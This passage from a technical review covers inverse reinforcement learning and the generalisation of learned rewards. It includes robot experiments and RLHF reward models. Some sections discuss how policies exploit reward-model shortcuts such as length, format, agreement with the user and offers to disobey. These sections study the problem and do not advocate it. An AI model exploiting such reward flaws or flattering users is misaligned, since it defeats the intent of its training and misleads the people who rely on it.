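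That single demonstration doesn't rule out a reward for reaching the end. A reward of 1 for the coin and 0.9 for the end fits both layouts. A robot with this reward would pass the moved-coin test, but if the coin on the left were worth half as much, it would walk to the empty right-hand end instead.

A demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more, given enough observations. Under the maximum-entropy model, the difference in reward between two paths is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better one. If the demonstrator goes for the coin 73% of the time in both layouts, then

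w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1,

and the only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

The same reasoning applies to any cue. If a feature accompanies success in one setting but not in another, it can't be the reason for success in both. To use this, a learner needs settings that differ in the relevant feature and a record of which setting each demonstration came from.

### Keeping groups of demonstrators apart

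Most IRL methods pool all demonstrations into one dataset and treat every recorded transition as an example of expert behaviour. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that pooling itself creates spurious correlations. In their first experiment, experts cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right by three routes. The first route has 40 trajectories, the second 10 and the third 1. (A caption gives 400, 25 and 3.)

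All three routes reach the goal, but a maximum-entropy learner that can score each route separately will reproduce these frequencies. It will therefore assign the first route a reward log 40 (about 3.7) higher than the third. This difference reflects how many people with each habit the experimenters happened to record.

Their remedy is to keep the demonstrations in groups and learn a reward that suits every group. The groups may differ in their dynamics, their starting states or the demonstrators' personal preferences, as long as everyone performs the same task nearly optimally. The method adapts invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for supervised learning in 2019. For each group, it computes

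penalty = ‖(average features in the group's demonstrations) − (expected features under the current reward)‖².

The difference inside the bars is the gradient from maximum-entropy IRL, computed for one group alone. If it is 0, fitting that group alone would not change the weights. The learner maximises the fit to all the groups minus the penalties, weighted by λ. (The paper's formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.) A neural network produces the features, and the penalty changes that network.

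Suppose there are two groups, one that always takes an upper route and one that always takes a lower route. The network has a feature with size m on the upper route and 0 on the lower one. If the current reward leads to the upper route with probability p, the two penalties are

m²(1 − p)² and m²p².

Their sum is at least m²/2 for every p, so the learner can remove the penalty only by shrinking m to 0, which deletes the feature. A feature for reaching the goal has the same count in both groups. Once the learned policy reaches the goal reliably, that feature adds no penalty, so the learner keeps it.

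An alternative is to optimise the reward for the group it fits worst. Ovinnikov and colleagues object that this can focus on an atypical group, such as the single trajectory on the third route.

In the grid, the ordinary learner and one with a penalty on large weights both rewarded the recorded routes. The invariance penalty gave a reward that took the different routes into account, and raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 improved it. The ordinary learner also overfitted in a second grid with five groups of 50 trajectories each, so unequal group sizes don't fully explain the problem. In that grid, a smoothness penalty, which limits how sharply the reward can change, gave a simpler reward but missed the general rise towards the goal, which the invariance penalty recovered. All these judgements come from looking at maps of the learned rewards.

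### Retraining under changed physics

The larger experiments used five simulated robots and ten demonstrations per robot. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards with three methods: AIRL, GAIL and a maximum-entropy method for large state spaces. They then froze each reward, randomly altered one physical property of the simulation, and trained a new policy from scratch. The properties were body mass, joint range, motor range and friction. The table gives the true return after a change in body mass, for rewards learned with AIRL:

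| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of the 60 such comparisons across all robots, methods and physical changes. It also helped in a lunar-landing game with altered gravity, wind and turbulence. It made little difference to the policies' performance during the original training, so an evaluation limited to that performance would have missed its value.

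It is less clear that the penalty worked by removing spurious correlations. With AIRL, the smoothness penalty, which does not use groups, already closed most of the gap for the walker, the hopper and HalfCheetah. Scores near 0 for the walker and the hopper also seem more likely to come from rewards that cannot train a new agent at all than from rewards that fail only when the mass changes moderately.

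The choice of λ also favours the method. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 and reported the best for each robot. They don't say how to choose λ without the true reward, and they name this tuning as the method's main limitation.

The biggest gap in the robot experiments is in the demonstrations, which were varied by adding random noise to about 30% of a pretrained policy's actions. The theory describes features that accompany success for one demonstrator but not for another, and these demonstrations had no such feature. The grid experiments did, but they included no measurement of regret. The robot results are good evidence that regularising a reward helps it train new agents, but weaker evidence about spurious correlations.

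### Too few groups, or the wrong differences

Invariance across groups can mislead a learner even with unlimited demonstrations. Suppose the coin always lies beside a red mat in one group's corridor and beside a blue lamp in the other's. Neither cue accompanies success in both groups, but a reward of 1 for each cue fits both groups exactly as well as a reward of 1 for the coin. A network could learn a single "mat or lamp" feature, which has the same count in both groups, so the penalty would not remove it. In a corridor with neither object, the learned reward would give the robot no reason to fetch the coin.

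A third group with a bare corridor would expose this mistake. But each corridor layout offers one choice, so it gives one equation. Separating the coin's weight from the weights of ten possible cues takes at least 11 layouts that differ in ways that make the equations independent.

Groups can also differ in something that matters. For example, some demonstrators might walk around a flower bed while others cut across it. The penalty pushes the learner to drop the flower bed from the reward, as if the difference were only one of personal habit, even if the owner cares a great deal about the flower bed. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that causally invariant features tend to be overly conservative and suggest later variants of invariant risk minimisation as a remedy.

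Their experiments don't show how serious these problems are, because they did not vary the number of groups, add a cue shared by every group, or include demonstrators who were careless about part of the task.

### When two demonstrators determine the reward

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for removing the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping. It assumes that the demonstrators share a reward but act under different dynamics or discount factors. It also assumes that each demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and that the learner knows each one's complete policy and environment.

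One demonstrator leaves a free choice for every state. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

explains the policy π perfectly. A second demonstrator gives a second expression for the same reward, with its own policy, dynamics and unknown function. Setting the two expressions equal produces one equation for each state and action. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns.

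Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. Rolland and colleagues stack the blocks

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ  I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

for all the actions into one matrix. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, is 2|S| − 1. The missing 1 stands for that constant.

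In the corridor with reversed controls, a second demonstrator presses "left" to reach the coin, which rules out the shaped reward that penalised pressing "left". With seven cells, the required rank is 13. The two demonstrators reach this rank, and so determine the reward of every cell and button, if a robot at an end can either push against the wall and stay there or turn back.

If the robot instead stays in an end cell permanently, the rank is only 12. The demonstrations then fail to rule out the bonus that alternates between odd and even cells, because neither demonstrator ever has the chance to break the alternation. Two environments can look completely different, as normal and reversed controls do, and still leave the same spurious reward possible.

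Two demonstrators in the same environment can be enough to determine the reward if one is more patient than the other. This works under the same condition that lets a single demonstrator determine a reward that ignores actions, but the learner has to know how patient each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* shows that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be false. But in the paper's experiments with more than two demonstrators, few sets of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the learner could usually have detected a bad guess.

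### Transfer without full identification

Some rewards can't be determined no matter how many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or stock prices. The coin's position is also exogenous if we count it as part of the state. A learner could add 5 to the reward of every state with the coin on the left, and no demonstrator's behavior would reveal the error, because none of them can move the coin. The error would matter only if the reward were given to a robot that could move the coin, because that robot would first move it to the left.

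An engineer usually needs only a reward that works in the next environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with two demonstrators gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if a demonstrator there would add no information about the reward. This is also a rank condition, and an engineer who knows the dynamics can check it before deployment.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with 400 states where wind blows the agent off course. The reward was never fully determined. After four demonstrators had acted under different wind patterns, adding more did not narrow it down further, but a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under new patterns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two demonstrators who faced random shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour with shocks of 0.6. Identifying the full reward there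 required a rank of 799, and the rank was only 552. The reward became exactly identifiable once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities.

These results require the demonstrators' policies to cover every state and give every action some probability, so there are no unfamiliar states. The transition probabilities must also be accurate, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore add a safety margin. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, a number measuring how far the matrix is from losing rank must exceed about 2.5 times the error in the transition tables.

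*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different two environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that behaviour there cannot reveal. Each set is a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin, and the angles between the two subspaces measure how closely they align. Adding a constant to the reward belongs to both sets, so the smallest angle is always 0. The second-smallest angle measures how close the sets come to sharing any other kind of change. The larger it is, the better a reward learned from both environments transfers to others.

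The smaller the angle between two crossing lines, the more an error in one line moves the crossing point. If the error shifts one line sideways by δ, the crossing point moves by δ divided by the sine of the angle, which is 2δ at 30 degrees and about 57δ at 1 degree. Similarly, two nearly identical environments can pass the rank test and still give a badly wrong reward when the number of demonstrations is finite.

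According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on this work, a large enough second angle allows transfer to arbitrary dynamics. With a single demonstrator, however, the learned reward does not transfer exactly even to all slightly altered versions of the demonstrator's environment, unless the designer restricts which rewards are possible. The loss is still small if the dynamics remain similar. Training environments should therefore differ greatly from each other, and the deployment environment should resemble at least one of them.

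### When varied levels create a false cue

Randomly generated levels can make a learned reward worse, even though they add variation. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, describe a game in which each level has 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, for 60 combinations. An expert plays three levels: one with 3 objects and 4 enemies, one with 5 objects and 1 enemy, and one with 7 objects and 2 enemies. The learner practises on levels drawn at random from all 60 combinations.

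AIRL trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's play from the learner's. Only 5% of the learner's levels match one of the expert's, so the discriminator can separate the two by the number of objects and enemies, regardless of how either played. Maximum-entropy IRL would have a similar problem. The expert's levels have 2.3 enemies on average and the learner's have 3.5, so the learned reward would penalise the presence of enemies even if the expert ignored them.

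Sestini and colleagues solve this by training the learner only on the levels that the expert played. The discriminator then can't use a level's contents to tell the learner from the expert, so it has to use behaviour. After training, they freeze the reward and train a new agent on the full range of levels.

The test used a grid game where the agent passes through two or three rooms to reach a goal. The rooms, goal and starting point change from level to level. When the reward was learned on 40 levels, with one demonstration in each, a new agent trained on that reward performed almost as well as the expert across the full range of levels. When the learner trained on the full range from the start, the same number of demonstrations gave a poor reward, and the discriminator's error quickly fell to almost 0, a sign that it had memorised the levels.

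Both versions used the same modified form of AIRL, so the difference comes from where the learner practised. The 40 levels still had to be varied enough for the reward to carry over to new ones. The other version failed because the levels differed between the expert and the learner, as well as from one demonstration to the next. Pooling causes a related problem in Ovinnikov and colleagues' grid, where the routes vary along with the number of recordings.

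### Choosing the variation

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, it helps to collect them in environments where the remaining candidate rewards would lead to different behavior, such as a corridor with the coin on the left.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the choice of environments as part of the learning problem. Rolland and colleagues credit Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh with showing that a learner that can keep choosing new environments for the expert can recover the reward up to a constant.

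Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, give the choice to a teacher who knows the true reward. They first prove that a single environment may be insufficient even with unlimited feedback of every kind, including comparisons between any two trajectories. Whether an environment is sufficient depends on which differences in features its trajectories can produce.

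A learned reward could move an amount ε of the coin's true weight of 1 to the right end of the corridor. When the coin is also at the right end, the total reward there is still 1, so feedback from that corridor can't reveal the shift. When the coin is on the left, its advantage over the right end falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε, so an agent maximizing the learned reward goes right instead of left if ε is above 0.5.

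Larian and colleagues also give an example of two small grids with the same features. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first. An engineer who can learn a reward in only one grid should choose the first.

Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), lists every constraint on the weights that any feedback in the training environments could supply. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover them all. Then it picks pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

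Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 small grids and 50 layouts of a game with lava, holding out 10 of each. An ordinary IRL method learned the reward from feedback chosen by HSCOT or from the same amount chosen at random, and they measured its regret in the held-out grids and layouts. With HSCOT, regret was 0 in the grids and close to 0 in the lava game for every type of feedback. Random choice left higher regret in both.

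Random teaching used more environments than HSCOT but covered only a small fraction of the possible constraints, so the number of environments does not explain the result. With demonstrations, HSCOT used 4.3 grids on average and random teaching used 5.2. In the lava game, HSCOT used 5.5 and random teaching used 7.1.

The lava game also shows that random variation can miss important features of the reward. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so comparisons between them gave little information about lava, the most important part of the reward. Emergency stops were more informative because people stop a robot just before it enters the lava.

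HSCOT is closer to an upper limit than to a practical method, because the teacher knows the true reward weights and the dynamics of every training environment and never makes a mistake. Someone who knew the weights could give them directly to the robot. The features were few and designed by hand, and the held-out layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments to future work.

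### Correlations that hold in every environment

Adding environments does not help separate two features that occur together in all of them. Suppose an engineer moves the coin through a thousand layouts but always uses a yellow one. These layouts constrain only the sum of the weights on "coin" and "yellow". A single layout with a grey coin or a yellow stone would do more to separate the two weights than all the others.

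The dashboard brake light is a harder case. Even with recordings of drivers in a hundred cities, a learner could not tell whether drivers brake for the light or for the traffic, because the brake pedal switches on the light in every car. An engineer who suspects the light can disconnect it in one car or hide it from the learner, but the recordings give no reason to suspect it.

An invariance penalty can't remove a spurious correlation that holds in every group. It keeps features that have the same relation to success in every group, which is true of the brake light as well as the traffic. Testing on held-out environments fails for the same reason. If lava had been orange in all of Larian and colleagues' layouts, and colour had been among the features, a reward that penalised orange floors would have passed on all ten held-out layouts.

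Such a reward can fail after deployment if the correlation holds only for the behaviour that people have recorded. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, the agent itself broke the link between joint speed and success by spinning its arm.

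## Do reward models for language models fail for the same two reasons?

Developers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) call the learned reward a reward model. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A neural network, usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, learns from these choices using the same loss as T-REX. The developers then freeze this network and use its scores, with a KL penalty, to train the chatbot.

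The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) counts learning a reward model from people's choices as IRL, because it infers their objectives from their behaviour. Choices take less work to collect than demonstrations, since picking the better of two responses is easier than writing an ideal one. But the survey's table of problem settings lists IRL and preference-based reinforcement learning separately, and puts both T-REX and RLHF under preference-based learning. Most of the evidence on reward models therefore concerns comparisons rather than demonstrations.

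Text also differs from a robot's surroundings in that its dynamics are known and never change. The state is the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the end. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model adds "is", the next state can only be "The color of the sky is".

This removes one of the failures described earlier. In the corridor, a shaped reward misled the robot once its controls worked in reverse, but a token always goes on the end of the text. Shaping also leaves the order of the responses to each prompt unchanged, provided there is no discounting and the shaping function Φ is 0 for every finished text. (A language model that runs programs or searches the web does have surroundings that can change.)

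Reward models also differ from the corridor learner in being pretrained. The corridor learner had no information about hazards, so its weight on them stayed at its initial value. A reward model starts from a network trained on a vast amount of text, so it may have information about subjects that never came up in the comparisons. That information could help it score new responses correctly, or it could lead it to rely on shortcuts.

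### New subjects, new writers and new wording

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* is the main early study of this question. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one set of instructions and tested them on another, for 69 such pairs of sets. In each test, the reward model had to pick which of two responses followed the instruction better, so random guessing would score 50%.

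Most of the changes were to the subject, difficulty, language or context, and were not designed to expose a particular mistake. The largest model, LLaMA-30B, generalised well across many of them. After training only on Python programming, it ranked 84% of responses about US history correctly. Larger models generalised better than smaller ones on these tests.

But Clymer and colleagues doubt that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions. They compared it with a rule that uses no training comparisons and picks the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more predictable to the original language model. Across the 69 changes, the trained model tended to be more accurate where the rule was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.7. Its choices matched the rule's on 70% of examples and the correct answer on only 66%.

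So a reward model can do well on a new subject because a shortcut still works there. This case is the bottom-left cell of the two-by-two test, where the features are new but the old correlation holds.

Later studies have measured narrower changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3% of familiar pairs correctly. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered accuracy only to 70.29%. Accuracy can fall further when the responses come from a different language model, whose style may differ. Llama models, for instance, tend to solve maths problems in a few structured steps, while Qwen models write longer solutions. The survey cites accuracy losses of up to 7% for implicit reward models on another model's responses.

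An implicit reward model has no separate final layer for scoring. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the comparisons. The reward of a response is then

β × log(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the reference model),

where β is a fixed number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this design with the usual explicit one. They trained both on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

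The implicit reward models usually did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on new subjects (two maths datasets and one of computer code). The explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of a response, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. The implicit reward depends on the probability of each word, so training can raise the reward of one response while leaving the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lowering it.

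Another possible explanation was that an implicit reward model also has to learn to write good responses, which is often harder than judging them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once. An implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not generate any correct routes.

Both designs used the same data, loss and original language models, but one did worse on new wording and the other on new subjects. This suggests that the two kinds of failure are at least partly separate. However, the comparison shows only which design was more accurate in each test, not how much accuracy either one lost.

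### Length, format and agreement

Clymer and colleagues also designed tests to expose particular shortcuts. In one, the preferred response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test, much like moving the coin to the other end of the corridor. In another, the responder was offered $100 to disobey the instruction, and LLaMA-30B gave higher scores to blatantly disobedient responses. On average, larger models did no better on these tests than smaller ones.

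Low perplexity looks like a spurious cue here, since there are many ways to answer badly and few ways to answer well. If reward models had learned this cue from the comparisons, they should rely on it most when it worked best in training. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation of this kind (0.2). They suggest instead that features common in the pretraining data, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, are easier for the network to pick up, though they call their evidence for this weak. This resembles the corridor example, where the larger of two features received most of the credit.

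By 2025, leading reward models scored at least 95% on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered those comparisons in 28 ways that preserve the meaning, or at least the correct ranking. Some changes were trivial, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text or adding typing errors. Others were designed to mislead the models, such as writing "# bad" after every line of the better program. The accuracy of ten of the best reward models fell substantially across models and types of change, in many cases to below 50%.

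The change to maths answers exposed a flaw in RewardBench. The correct solution always had its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. If the model had relied only on format, its accuracy would have fallen below 5%, so it also used the content. But no one could tell from its original RewardBench score how much of its accuracy came from the boxes.

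Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which comparisons a reward model can rank only after training on them. They used two datasets of real conversations, PRISM with about 57,900 comparisons and Community with about 137,000. For each dataset, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets. Each comparison was in the training data of 20 of these models and absent from that of the other 5. They defined memorisation as

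(average probability of the right choice with the pair in training) − (average probability without it).

If the 20 models give the preferred response an average probability of 0.9 and the other 5 give it 0.4, memorisation is 0.5.

Such cases were rare. The models ranked most comparisons correctly whether or not they had trained on them, so these results don't show that reward models generally fail on new preferences. The failures were concentrated in comparisons where a shortcut gave the wrong answer. In PRISM, the comparisons that needed the most memorisation had very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word. The models had learned to favour longer and more complex responses, and got the exceptions right only after training on them. They also favoured responses that complied with the request, and had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

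In PRISM, which has responses from 21 language models, the strongest influence on the learned reward was which model had written each response. People preferred some models' responses overall, so a model's style was a useful guide, but it failed on unseen comparisons where a usually weaker model had given the better response. Such a reward may be unreliable for a new language model, either because the comparisons never covered its style or because its style resembles a favoured model's but its responses are not as good.

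The evidence on agreement with the user is weaker. Measures of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, together explained little of the models' performance, with one exception. The models did markedly worse on unseen comparisons where only the preferred response accepted the user's framing of a question without challenge. We would expect a reward that favours agreement to do better on those comparisons.

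Verhoeven and colleagues found that measured features of the responses and details of how each dataset was collected accounted for 52% of the variation in performance on unseen comparisons in PRISM and 38% in Community. These are associations, not established causes, and each estimate for an unseen comparison comes from only five models. A more limited check with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

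The study did not train chatbots on these rewards, so it cannot show how much a policy would exploit the preference for length. Verhoeven and colleagues cite other research in which developers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features and often lost little performance. Those reward models may have contributed little beyond rewarding the same surface features.

Newer tests look for cases where such shortcuts fail. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs each style of response with a prompt that asks for it. A terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward that always favours the longer response must get one of these wrong. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches a large pool of prompts for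 responses on which two reward models disagree most. This finds difficult cases with few human labels but will tend to miss a shortcut that both models use.

### Training against changes in wording

One way to remove a shortcut is to show the learner a counterfactual, the same response with only the shortcut changed. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that uses a causal model to create extra training data, aiming to separate signals that depend on the prompt from artefacts that do not.

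Wu and colleagues use a simpler kind of counterfactual, the paraphrase. They penalise the reward model for giving different scores to an original and its paraphrase, since the meaning has not changed. The table gives the percentage of correct rankings on the original RewardBench comparisons and on the altered ones:

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
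|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy on altered comparisons by 3 to 4 points in three categories, even though most of the alterations were unlike the paraphrases in training. Language models trained with the new reward also produced the better response in up to 59% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained with the standard reward.

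Wu and colleagues report that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on difficult chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original comparisons. In the safety category the drop also shrank, although the new reward model was worse on both the original and the altered comparisons. In reasoning, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing alone rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

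The method also can't remove a shortcut that paraphrasing preserves. A paraphrase of a long response is usually long too, and a paraphrase of a refusal is still a refusal, so a reward that depends on length or compliance could satisfy the penalty. Invariance penalties likewise can't remove cues that appear in every group.

### Learning from expert solutions

Some researchers apply IRL to language models, learning the reward from behaviour rather than from comparisons. One use is to find out what reward a finished chatbot appears to pursue. *IR³* (2026) trains a reward function to distinguish a model's responses after RLHF from its responses before. It assumes that RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the logarithm of that factor gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

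*IR³* acknowledges that different rewards can still produce the same policy, the problem Ng and Russell noticed. *Learning from Failures* (2025) says earlier work of this kind has the same ambiguity, and uses failures as constraints to rule out some spurious rewards.

IRL can also supply the reward for training a language model. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with R-AIRL, an adaptation of AIRL. The demonstrations are worked solutions to questions in arithmetic, medicine and science. A second network, the critic, estimates the probability D that a solution is good, and the language model receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

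Labelling every expert solution as good and every learner solution as bad would let the critic succeed by recognising the expert's writing style. In such data, expert authorship and good reasoning always occur together, like the coin and the right-hand end of the corridor.

Fanconi and colleagues separate a solution's quality from who wrote it. They label a learner's solution as good if it reaches the same answer as the expert's, and they insert errors into copies of the expert's solutions and label those as bad. Sestini and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in games by letting the learner practise only on levels that the expert had played.

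The results depended heavily on how often the critic gave a score. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 85.8% of unseen arithmetic questions correctly when the critic scored each solution once, but 38.4% when the critic scored every token. Training the model to imitate the expert solutions directly gave 70.1%. The best of three versions beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, although picking the best version each time favours the method.

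The rewards from the critic that trained the policy with 38.4% accuracy still separated good solutions from bad ones to some extent. Sampling 16 solutions to each question from that policy and keeping the one with the highest reward raised accuracy to 55.7%. Tien and colleagues found the same problem in robots, where rewards that ranked trajectories accurately still trained poor policies.

In a science task, too, the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the critic scored more tokens. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to noise, arguing that scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes. If so, neither unfamiliar states nor spurious correlations explain the failure, but their results do not rule out that the policy was exploiting a shortcut.

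They also tested transfer by using the learned rewards to choose among solutions that another language model had written. The rewards improved accuracy in all 18 combinations. Twelve of these used different datasets for learning and testing, and their gains reached 13 percentage points. This is encouraging evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations can carry over to new subjects and to solutions from other models.

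But choosing among 16 ready-made solutions is a much easier test than relearning, because it gives the model little opportunity to find text that the reward overvalues. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes that an improving policy can leave a fixed reward model's training distribution, and that several methods therefore keep updating the reward alongside the policy. R-AIRL does this too, so its training results do not show whether the final reward could train a new policy without further updates.

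The studies of comparisons also don't show which shortcuts a reward learned from demonstrations would use. A reward model trained on comparisons can learn to favour length because people more often chose the longer response. R-AIRL's critic is less likely to learn this, because the expert solutions with inserted errors are about as long as the correct ones. But this protection partly depends on questions with a definite answer, which let the method credit the learner's own good solutions. A letter of condolence has no final answer to match, so on that task the critic might go back to recognising the expert's style.
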